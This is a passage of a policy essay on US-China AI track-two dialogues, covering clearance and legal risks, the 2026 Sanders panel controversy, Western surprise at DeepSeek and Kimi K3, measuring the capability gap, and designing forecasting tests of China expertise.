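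Finally, officials may ignore the results. Edelman defended Track II by telling Brookings that people in government rely on outside experts because they don't have time to hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies. But they probably don't have time to read 50-page studies either. On the CISS podcast, the speakers spent about six minutes discussing whether Track II is "merely talking", but all of them had a stake in the answer.

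Supporters claim some influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, says statements such as those from IDAIS have informed official negotiations. An American participant in the Thailand meeting credits Track II with helping to put AI on the agenda of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit. In both military dialogues, though, the people who take the results to officials seem to matter more than the documents. Shanahan and his colleagues can summarize a meeting in ten minutes for someone who already trusts them. The weakness of this method is that it depends on who is in office. After an election, a former official's old colleagues may have left government too, and the Pentagon may not ask for a briefing.

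## Legal, political and security risks of this work

Taking part in these dialogues can cause problems years later. An American may be denied a security clearance, and a Chinese scientist may have to explain a trip abroad to the authorities. Organizations can lose political support at home. A meeting could also harm people who never attended it if it helps a rival build a more dangerous system.

### Clearances, vetting and trade lists

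Officials need a security clearance to handle secret information, and investigators look at an applicant's foreign travel and contacts. According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make an American clearance harder to get. People have also told 80,000 Hours that a background in China, possibly even a visit, could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. It doesn't name the jobs or the people, so this warning is harder to check.

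80,000 Hours expects fewer problems for someone who worked in China for a foreign news outlet than for someone who worked there for an organization affiliated with the Chinese government. The institutes that advise Chinese ministries on AI are mostly state-backed, so the jobs that would teach an analyst most about Chinese policy may also do the most damage to a later job application in Washington. Junior staff who hope to move into government therefore have a reason to avoid China work, even at organizations that don't require clearances.

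Chinese nationals in the West also face security checks. Since September 2020, Britain has required security vetting for students from China and certain other countries who want to do postgraduate work in AI and other subjects with possible military uses. China can also be wary of foreign ties, and more than six months of study abroad may disqualify a Chinese citizen from some police posts.

People who have done nothing wrong can also come under suspicion. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with hiding his links to China from a government funder. They dropped the case a year later, and the next month the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the program under which he had been charged. 80,000 Hours suggests that Chinese nationals weigh the political situation carefully before becoming China analysts at American think tanks. If many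 decide against it, the field will lose applicants who could read a Chinese draft standard without a translator.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts trade with institutions including Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and BAAI. Americans need a license to send them certain goods, software and technology. The list doesn't forbid conversation, and published research is generally outside the export rules, so an American can normally discuss a published paper with someone at BAAI. Sharing unpublished technical details might require a license.

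Organizations sometimes read export rules more broadly than they need to. In May 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering association, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A small non-profit without an export lawyer may avoid listed institutes altogether, and nobody will notice the missed meetings.

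### The Senate panel of April 2026

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke alongside Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined online from China.

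Five weeks earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers in the United States, so critics could present the panel as Chinese experts helping an American politician hold back American AI. Before the panel, Fox News described Xue and Zeng as officials linked to China's science ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Domino Theory. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

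Pekingnology published a full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. The newsletter's founder used to work for Xinhua, but Sanders streamed the event, so anyone with the recording can check the transcript. Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from causing a catastrophe. He mentioned a statement that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported, which called for a stop to superintelligence. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI system completely safe.

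Xue called international efforts to manage AI risk fragmented and not very effective. He rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China, and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together on safety standards and protocols. When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue described a system that acts quickly, corrects itself later and avoids heavy punishment where it may not work. He conceded that the system still had weaknesses.

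Neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned data centers or export controls. Sanders himself brought up data centers, in his opening and closing remarks.

### What the Bitcoin Policy Institute alleged

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May 2026, soon used the panel as evidence for a larger accusation. Sam Lyman, who wrote it, had been Bessent's senior adviser and chief speechwriter, and had earlier worked for Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure.

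Lyman alleges a foreign campaign against American AI with three sources:

- Chinese and Russian state media.
- American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai.
- Foreign billionaires, mainly Hansjörg Wyss of Switzerland and Alan Parker of Britain, whose foundations give to American advocacy groups.

Lyman calls the Sanders panel the "culmination" of this campaign. Some of his evidence is easy to check, such as the articles Chinese outlets published under their own names about how data centers raise American electricity bills, and Xue and Zeng's frequent appearances in Chinese state media. His claims about the panel are weaker.

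| Lyman's claim | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Two of the four panelists were Chinese government affiliates | Broadly right. Xue is a counsellor of the State Council and chairs a national committee on AI governance, and Zeng sits on that committee |
| Xue repeated his criticism of export controls at the panel | Wrong. He didn't mention them |
| Xue had criticized the controls on Chinese television less than three months earlier | Wrong. The interview was 14 months earlier |
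| The panel was the culmination of a foreign influence campaign | Not shown. Lyman has no evidence that any of his three sources arranged or paid for it |

Lyman leaves open whether his three sources "formally coordinate" and relies on the fact that they favor the same outcome. But people can oppose data centers for different reasons. A Virginia family that opposes them because it worries about its electricity bill isn't working for Beijing just because China Daily has also written about electricity bills.

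A fairer criticism of the panel, which doesn't assume secret coordination, is that it could have given viewers who knew little about China too favorable a picture of Chinese regulation. Both Chinese speakers hold official posts, and China would benefit if only the United States slowed down. Sanders told the audience that both men were on the AI governance committee, but not that Xue advises the State Council. Nobody asked either of them about censorship, or whether China would accept the limits that the American speakers wanted for American companies.

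Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Singham, Wyss and Parker didn't respond when Fox News asked them for comment on Lyman's report. Fox doesn't mention asking Xue or Zeng, and neither seems to have replied publicly. Sanders had defended the exchange a week before the report came out, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He welcomed the coming talks between Trump and Xi and said they should allow top scientists to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behavior.

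Lyman accepts that the two governments may one day have to negotiate over AI safety, but wants to keep foreign influence out of the debate until then. The same month, the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

### The letters from Congress

On 4 June three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI director, Kash Patel, and to the two heads of Trump's science and technology council. They referred to evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns against American AI, according to Gizmodo, and asked for a briefing by 18 June. The committee's announcement, *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*, cites Lyman's report and attacks Sanders's bill, but doesn't mention the panel.

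Portuondo (2026) points out in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* that the reports behind the letter show funding relationships and similar messages, but not direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Food & Water Watch, which has led the push for a moratorium on data centers, dismissed the claims as "disingenuous attacks" tied to large technology companies. When asked whether he worried that China was funding the movement, Trump said he did not.

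On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further and asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche for a full investigation, in a letter copied to the director of the CIA (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). He cited the panel as part of the problem and noted that one speaker came from Tsinghua, which he linked to Chinese defense research.

Cotton also stated some of Lyman's claims more strongly than Lyman had. Lyman left open whether there was coordination, but Cotton described a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party". Lyman took the claim that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network from an Indian police charge sheet, which is an accusation. Cotton wrote that "various investigations" had found it to be true. The next day The Washington Times (2026) reported that Cotton had "disclosed" a covert Chinese effort, although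 his letter cites only Lyman's public report and a 2023 New York Times article.

Some covert activity was real. On the day of Cotton's letter, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced a ban on two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. Their users had drafted posts, comments and cartoons about tariffs and data centers, but the campaigns don't appear to have worked, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Fake accounts are not evidence against a professor who speaks under his own name, but a commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that China's covert efforts made Sanders's event look "even more reprehensible".

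On 21 July six House Republicans also wrote to Blanche, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Gooden (2026). They relied on Lyman's report and OpenAI's findings but didn't mention the panel. They asked whether organizations that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to disclose political work they do in the United States on behalf of foreign governments or other foreign principals. Agreeing with a Chinese official doesn't make anyone a foreign agent, but a risk organization that takes money from a Chinese host and then campaigns on a subject the host raised could face questions about whether it should have registered.

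Nobody seems to have faced charges over the panel, and its consequences have been mostly political. Six weeks after the public discussion, a request for a federal investigation included it. Criticism came from Republicans and their allies, but also from the Washington Post's editorial board, which called Sanders's approach a dangerous fantasy.

AI companies have their own reasons to be careful. On the day of the panel, two senators asked nine of them how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). OpenAI still hosted Concordia AI that October, but a more cautious company might have declined.

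### Chinese participants and foreigners in China

Chinese scientists who talk to foreigners have to consider China's counter-espionage law. Since a revision in July 2023, it has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests" as well as state secrets. The law does not define the limits of those interests, so a researcher may be unable to tell whether it covers an unpublished safety test. Shortly before the revision took effect, security officers raided Capvision, a firm that arranged paid conversations between Chinese experts and clients, many of them foreign. State television accused the firm of helping foreigners obtain secrets. Unpaid dialogues differ from Capvision's business, but their Chinese participants also spend hours answering foreigners' questions.

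They may also face limits on travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and to report on their trips if they went anyway. The authorities apparently feared that travelers would reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain them. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel. Such limits didn't stop Concordia's visit, and it is hard to know how widely they apply or whether they still do, because both reports describe private instructions.

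The counter-espionage law applies to foreigners in China too, and foreign non-profits must follow a law on overseas NGOs that took effect in 2017. They must find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police to open an office. To hold a single event, they need a Chinese partner, which files the plans with the police in advance. The law treats exchanges between universities separately, so the Oxford groups can probably work with Tsinghua more easily than an independent non-profit can.

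Being careful doesn't remove the risk of detention. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that tries to prevent wars. The Chinese foreign ministry noted that his employer had not registered under the NGO law. Most Western observers believed that China was retaliating for Canada's arrest of a Huawei executive nine days earlier. China freed Kovrig in September 2021, just after the executive was allowed to go home. His job, much like an AI policy researcher's, involved interviewing people and writing reports. Few foreign researchers have been detained like this, but one case is enough to make an employer hesitate to approve a trip.

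Sanctions can also punish researchers for their governments' decisions. In March 2021 the European Union, Britain and other Western governments imposed sanctions on Chinese officials, and China responded with sanctions on European politicians, academics and institutions, including MERICS, the Berlin institute where Fynn Heide once worked. 80,000 Hours describes the measures as a ban on traveling to China or doing business with it. MERICS researchers could still read Chinese documents, but they lost the chance to question the people who wrote them.

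### Knowledge that dialogues could spread

IAPS has examined two ways unofficial talks about advanced AI could harm people who are not taking part. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual uses, such as systems that write code for cyberattacks. The other is disclosing how capable a country's systems are when its government wants to keep that secret.

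Proliferation is hard to avoid because safety research often makes AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, but also more useful to anyone who wants to use it, including an army. A rival that learns such a technique might catch up, which could make both sides hurry and cut corners. If more developers had the relevant knowledge, it would also be more likely that one of them is careless.

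Participants could reveal capabilities on purpose, perhaps to build trust, or by accident. The answer to a seemingly harmless question about which research areas a company is investing in might show what its systems can already do. A rival could then prepare a defense, attack a weakness, or act more boldly because it no longer fears an unknown capability. IAPS is less sure whether disclosure would speed up an AI race. In one formal model, more information made a race more dangerous, but in a later one this happened only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. IAPS therefore considers national security the stronger reason for caution.

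IAPS thinks many useful subjects carry little of either risk:

| Subject | Examples with lower risk |
|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and simulated attacks |
| Regulation | What has worked in each country, and which risks need international rules |
| Limiting proliferation | Norms for what researchers should publish |
| Safety techniques | Detecting unusual behavior, stopping models from seeking too much influence, keeping several AI systems safe when they interact |
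| Model tests | Rules for testing, and technical details of tests for a model's ability to evade oversight |

These are judgments, and IAPS doesn't present them as experimental results. It also leaves out the risk that a participant's laptop gets hacked during a trip, and doesn't say how much safety a dialogue should give up to prevent leaks. The tradeoff matters because the details that would help a Chinese laboratory most may be the ones the American government least wants it to have.

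Meetings of senior scientists are probably a minor source of leaks. Chinese and American researchers read each other's papers, and several Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download. The risk is greater when employees of AI companies attend, because they know things that their employers haven't published.

### Publicity and foreign money

Governments and companies like to be seen with respected foreigners. If a Western scientist praises one Chinese regulation and criticizes another, a state broadcaster can air the praise and leave out the criticism. Visitors to Chinese laboratories may help advertise Chinese models. The companies that declined to meet advisers to the US Congress had reason to fear bad publicity. Anyone who speaks at an official conference lends it some credibility, even if the speech is critical.

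Speaking at WAIC is sometimes worth that downside, because the speech may reach officials who don't read English papers. A guest accomplishes more by saying something specific about loss of control than by endorsing cooperation in general.

Chinese AI safety groups that take foreign money could be suspected of wanting to slow China down, as American groups already are in China. No Chinese group seems to have faced this accusation publicly. But Lyman's report shows how it might work, because he treats foreign grants to American environmental groups as evidence against their position on data centers.

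The Western donor could also face criticism. Lyman criticizes Parker's Oak Foundation for supporting the Global Environmental Institute, a Beijing organization that has trained Chinese officials. An American foundation that funded AI safety training for officials in Beijing should expect the same criticism. Refusing all foreign money would protect a Chinese group's reputation, but Chinese donors might not pay for research on catastrophic risks, or might want it to stay close to official priorities.

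### Precautions and their costs

The Chatham House Rule and off-the-record meetings protect speakers, but make it harder to refute a false account of the meeting. Sanders, by contrast, streamed his panel, so anyone can check that Xue never mentioned export controls. But Xue and Zeng were also speaking to two governments and the press, and might have been franker about Chinese policy in private.

Organizers can also describe their guests more fully. Sanders could have mentioned Xue's position at the State Council in one sentence. His critics would still have cited the position, but they couldn't have presented it as something the audience didn't know.

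American participants sometimes consult their government before and after a dialogue, as the group that met in Thailand did. This helps them avoid giving away secrets and makes it harder to accuse them of acting for China, but it also gives the Chinese participants a reason to see them as representatives of the Pentagon. Meeting in Singapore or Switzerland avoids the Chinese NGO law and the need for American visas, but it costs more, and Chinese officials are less likely to drop in for an hour.

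Travelers to China commonly carry a phone and laptop with nothing sensitive on them. This is cheap, though inconvenient. Legal advice on export controls and foreign-agent rules is more expensive, and is hardest to afford for organizations with three or four China specialists. These organizations could share a lawyer, since many of their questions about listed institutes will be the same.

80,000 Hours recommends consulting a good network before acting and not acting unilaterally, because one person's mistake could harm everyone who works with China. But in a field of about 40 identifiable specialists, a few established people could end up deciding who may approach whom. Someone with a new idea should ask them what could go wrong, but need not drop the idea whenever one of them objects.

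## What surprises about Chinese AI say about Western monitoring

If Western organizations monitored Chinese AI badly, one sign would be that it kept surprising them. It has certainly surprised somebody. On 27 January 2025, news about the Chinese company DeepSeek wiped $589 billion off the value of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and in July 2026 another Chinese model led American commentators to announce that their country had lost its lead. But a surprise on its own doesn't show why people were unprepared. There are four possibilities:

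1. The facts were secret.
2. The facts were public, but nobody in the West had read them.
3. Someone had read them but had not told the people who needed to know.
4. Someone had told those people, and they didn't believe it.

A surprise is clear evidence of a shortage of people who read Chinese only if the facts were public and went unread. An organization that never consults its analysts needs better communication, and one that dismisses what they report would probably dismiss a second report too. A surprise can also have several causes, since a company may publish its methods but hide how many chips it owns.

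### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, avoided publicity. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that he had given only two interviews, both to Waves, a brand of the business outlet 36Kr. The first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), described his plan to build human-level AI. The second, *Unveiling DeepSeek* (Yu, 2024), came after DeepSeek had started a price war. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation of the second interview, and a blog post, ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), drew attention to it. These sources and the company's own releases make up a fairly long public record.

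| Date | What became public | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | First Waves interview: High-Flyer has named its new AI organization DeepSeek | Chinese |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek V2, with a paper; it costs about one-seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo | English paper, Chinese press |
| 17 July 2024 | Second Waves interview | Chinese |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of the R1 reasoning model | Both |
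| Late November 2024 | ChinaTalk's translation, which calls DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" | English |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek V3, with a technical report that puts the final training run at about $5.6 million | English |
| 31 December 2024 | ArnoldIT's post about the translation | English |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, with a paper; Liang attends a government symposium | English paper, Chinese television |

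Western specialists had noticed DeepSeek by the middle of 2024, six months before the crash. The second interview in the Chinese magazine Waves reported that the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. It also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who believed DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" and that Chinese models would become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars.

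Investors reacted much later. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% on 27 January, and the Nasdaq fell by 3.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%. DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's App Store, and Donald Trump called its release a "wakeup call" for American companies (Athrappully 2025). Chinese leaders reacted sooner than investors. Television footage from the symposium shows Liang among academics and officials, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, and within weeks he was invited to meet Xi Jinping.

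Some of the facts were secret, including how many chips DeepSeek had, and no amount of reading would have settled that number. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had upwards of 50,000 of the newer Hopper chips. The number mattered to investors because the more chips DeepSeek had, the weaker the evidence that good AI needs few of them.

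Language does explain one delay, the roughly four months before the second interview appeared in English. It was worth reading sooner. Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result, because their training methods were weaker and they used data less efficiently. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. When R1 came out, many people took it as proof that American export controls had failed. Readers of the interview could have replied that DeepSeek's founder considered those controls his main obstacle.

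By then, though, the translation had been available for about two months, and the technical facts had been in English from the start. DeepSeek published its V3 report a month before the crash, so language doesn't explain why any investor missed it.

Disbelief seems to have mattered more, and it was common in China too. One of Liang's business partners recalled a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about building a cluster of 10,000 chips. The partner had thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could do that, according to Fortune (2025). Liang thought V2 had surprised Silicon Valley because the innovation came from a Chinese company, and that it would have been quite ordinary from an American one. In a comment under the translation, a past ChinaTalk guest admitted predicting in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, partly because of what they had heard about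 strict Chinese regulation.

The surprise over DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that the West has too few people who read Chinese. Western specialists had read about the company and published what they knew, but most of the people who were surprised had either not heard them or not taken them seriously. More readers of Chinese in 2023 might still have helped a little, by giving people more time to absorb the idea of a serious Chinese competitor.

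### Kimi K3 and CnAISDA

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced a very large model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking and cost 40% less. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. American technology shares came under pressure again, the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* ("China's AI developers are catching up").

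Moonshot was already known. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing center, had judged an earlier Kimi model to be the most capable in China in November 2025 (CAISI). But companies rarely reveal how good a model is before they release it, so K3's performance was mostly an ordinary commercial secret.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distillation, which here means training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, some of the best early evidence about K3 was also in America, in Anthropic's own usage records, and someone reading Chinese documents would not have found it.

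The surprise also came partly from overestimating K3. Within a week, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In the test, models tried to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. By mid-September, K3 had slipped from third to ninth in a general ranking as newer models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

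CnAISDA better supports the argument for having more people who can read Chinese. Its launch in Paris in February 2025 was easy to notice, and an English-language opinion article described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Yet four months later, Singer and colleagues wrote that "little has been publicly reported" about it and offered the first comprehensive analysis. They surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Much of the material was therefore already public, but no one who had read it had written about it in English.

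However, even with both documents and interviews, Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how CnAISDA was connected to the government. It is also unclear whether the four-month wait for their analysis did any harm. No market fell, and no Western government seems to have made a worse decision because the analysis came in June rather than March.

### Measuring the gap without reading Chinese

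Anyone can test a released model, whether or not they read Chinese. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for some tests being harder than others and for models not all being given the same tests.

CAISI (2026) uses a simple version of this method. If model *i* has capability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

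p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It then estimates when an American model first reached the Chinese model's current capability.

In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Two of CAISI's tests were not public, so a developer can't easily train for them. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and might welcome evidence of an American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed a steady gap, while CAISI's showed a widening one.

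In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on cyberattacks. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

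In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indices the day after its release and got very different results. News outlets also report gaps as percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a lower one.

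| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
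| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ChinaTechNews, June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Chinese and American models | About 3% |

Epoch's two figures measure different things, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. The percentages are the hardest to interpret. Two models can be 3% apart on a test because they are equally good or because the test is too easy to separate them. Seven weeks after China Daily's record low, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

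K3 was not very unusual on Epoch's index. Its lag of about five months was short, but Epoch had already recorded a lag of four months. Someone who followed the index, even without knowing any Chinese, would have expected a good Chinese model that summer and been only mildly surprised by this one.

The measures do have limits. An index that gives each model a single score hides uneven abilities. K3 beat every other model at building web pages but did worse in advanced mathematics than an American model seven months older. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that developers also buy training data for the tests on which they trail, though it regards the resulting scores as genuine. Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can afford to run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the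 Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Models that only their developers can test are a bigger problem. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Chinese developers can hold models back too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cyber capabilities. Until Z.ai released them, a comparison limited to open-weight models would have left out what may have been the strongest model in China.

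The British comparison covers only hacking, and its simulated networks have no defenders. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to maximize their performance. It also warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview's jump.

In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee. The committees concluded that China was no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Mythos Preview was five months old by September, so the gap was within the four to seven months that the British institute had measured in July. Officials who had treated six months as a guaranteed lead were mistaken,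 because the figure was an average.

Testing a model can't show what its developer or the Chinese government will do next, such as whether Beijing will restrict foreign access to China's best models. Chinese documents only sometimes help. A writer for Lingua Sinica who follows Chinese AI closely had seen very little public discussion in China's AI safety community of how to govern AI agents before one agent became popular. When he visited companies in May 2026, he learned that they had been working on the problem for months.

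The same visit offers some support for relying on Western tests of capability. A Chinese researcher said that colleagues used Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis to judge new models because they didn't consider Chinese benchmarks reliable.

### How much the surprises prove

A fall in the stock market doesn't show what analysts knew. On 27 January 2025 investors had to guess how cheaper AI would affect Nvidia's sales, and people who knew DeepSeek well could disagree about that. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, doubted the same day that DeepSeek was as dangerous to Nvidia as many assumed. One Wall Street analyst thought DeepSeek would be good for Nvidia, because cheaper AI would speed up adoption. The $589 billion drop in Nvidia's market value measures how much investors changed their minds, and only some of them can have been unaware of DeepSeek.

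The cases are also chosen in hindsight. In July 2024 DeepSeek was one of seven Chinese startups building large models, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were building them too. Articles that praised DeepSeek are easy to find, but somebody was probably praising each of the others. An analyst who told investors to watch all eleven companies would have been right about DeepSeek but not very helpful. People also rarely write articles about releases that turn out as expected or worse. DeepSeek claimed that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models, and the error caused no panic when the model proved to be about eight months behind.

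American progress surprises people as well. According to the British institute, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen and prompted international warnings. Both models came from companies that publish in English, in a country with many Western analysts. If American AI progress surprises people about as often as Chinese progress does, the surprises are probably due to AI being hard to predict.

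Some apparent failures of monitoring involve risks that were already known. The House committees compare Chinese AI with Huawei, whose network equipment the House Intelligence Committee called a threat in 2012. That warning was public, in English, and came from Congress. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. More China analysts would have made no difference without cheaper alternatives.

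These objections show only that a few famous surprises can't establish whether Western monitoring is good or bad, because nobody has counted the developments that didn't surprise Western observers.

### What a fair test would look like

A better test would compare forecasts made on the same day, on the same questions, by China specialists who read Chinese, AI experts who don't, and people with a good general record in forecasting. Nobody seems to have done this for Chinese AI.

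The questions need dates and clear rules for deciding the answer. The prediction by ChinaTalk's guest that China would be "lagging for a while" has neither, so the guest could fairly say that it had not been precisely wrong. A much better example is scaling01's forecast that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

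Knowing Chinese should matter least for capability forecasts like this one. The test would also need questions on policy and company behavior, where documents and contacts might help, such as whether TC260's next national standard on generative AI will mention biological weapons, or whether Moonshot will publish the weights of its next model within a month of announcing it. A matching set of questions about American companies and regulators would show whether China is harder to predict than the United States.

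A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the specialists' average score were better by 0.03, and the difference on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.15, the test would need nearly 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, and more if many of the questions depended on the same events.

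If the specialists did better, the organizers could find out why by giving a random half of the general forecasters good English translations of Chinese documents every week. If that half caught up with the specialists, the field would mainly need more translation. If it didn't, the specialists' advantage would have to come from judgment, experience or contacts.

Participants should also write down what they had read before each forecast. When an event surprised them, the notes would show whether they had missed the relevant document or read it and not believed it.

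## Whether language or access and trust is the scarcer resource

A forecasting contest could test whether translated documents help people predict developments in Chinese AI. But catastrophic-risk organizations also want China specialists to talk with people in China and advise governments, and more translation might not help much with either task.

An organization that can afford one more post should look for its binding constraint. This is the input whose increase would raise results most, because the organization already has some of the others to spare. Suppose a useful dialogue needs two analysts who read Chinese and one trusted Chinese counterpart. A group with *A* analysts and *C* counterparts can then sustain this many dialogues, rounded down:

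D = min(A/2, C)

Each dialogue takes two analysts and one counterpart. With six analysts and one counterpart, the group can sustain only one dialogue, and four analysts have no part in it. A seventh analyst would not change this, but a second and a third counterpart would each make another dialogue possible. Three dialogues would occupy all six analysts, so a fourth counterpart would add nothing.

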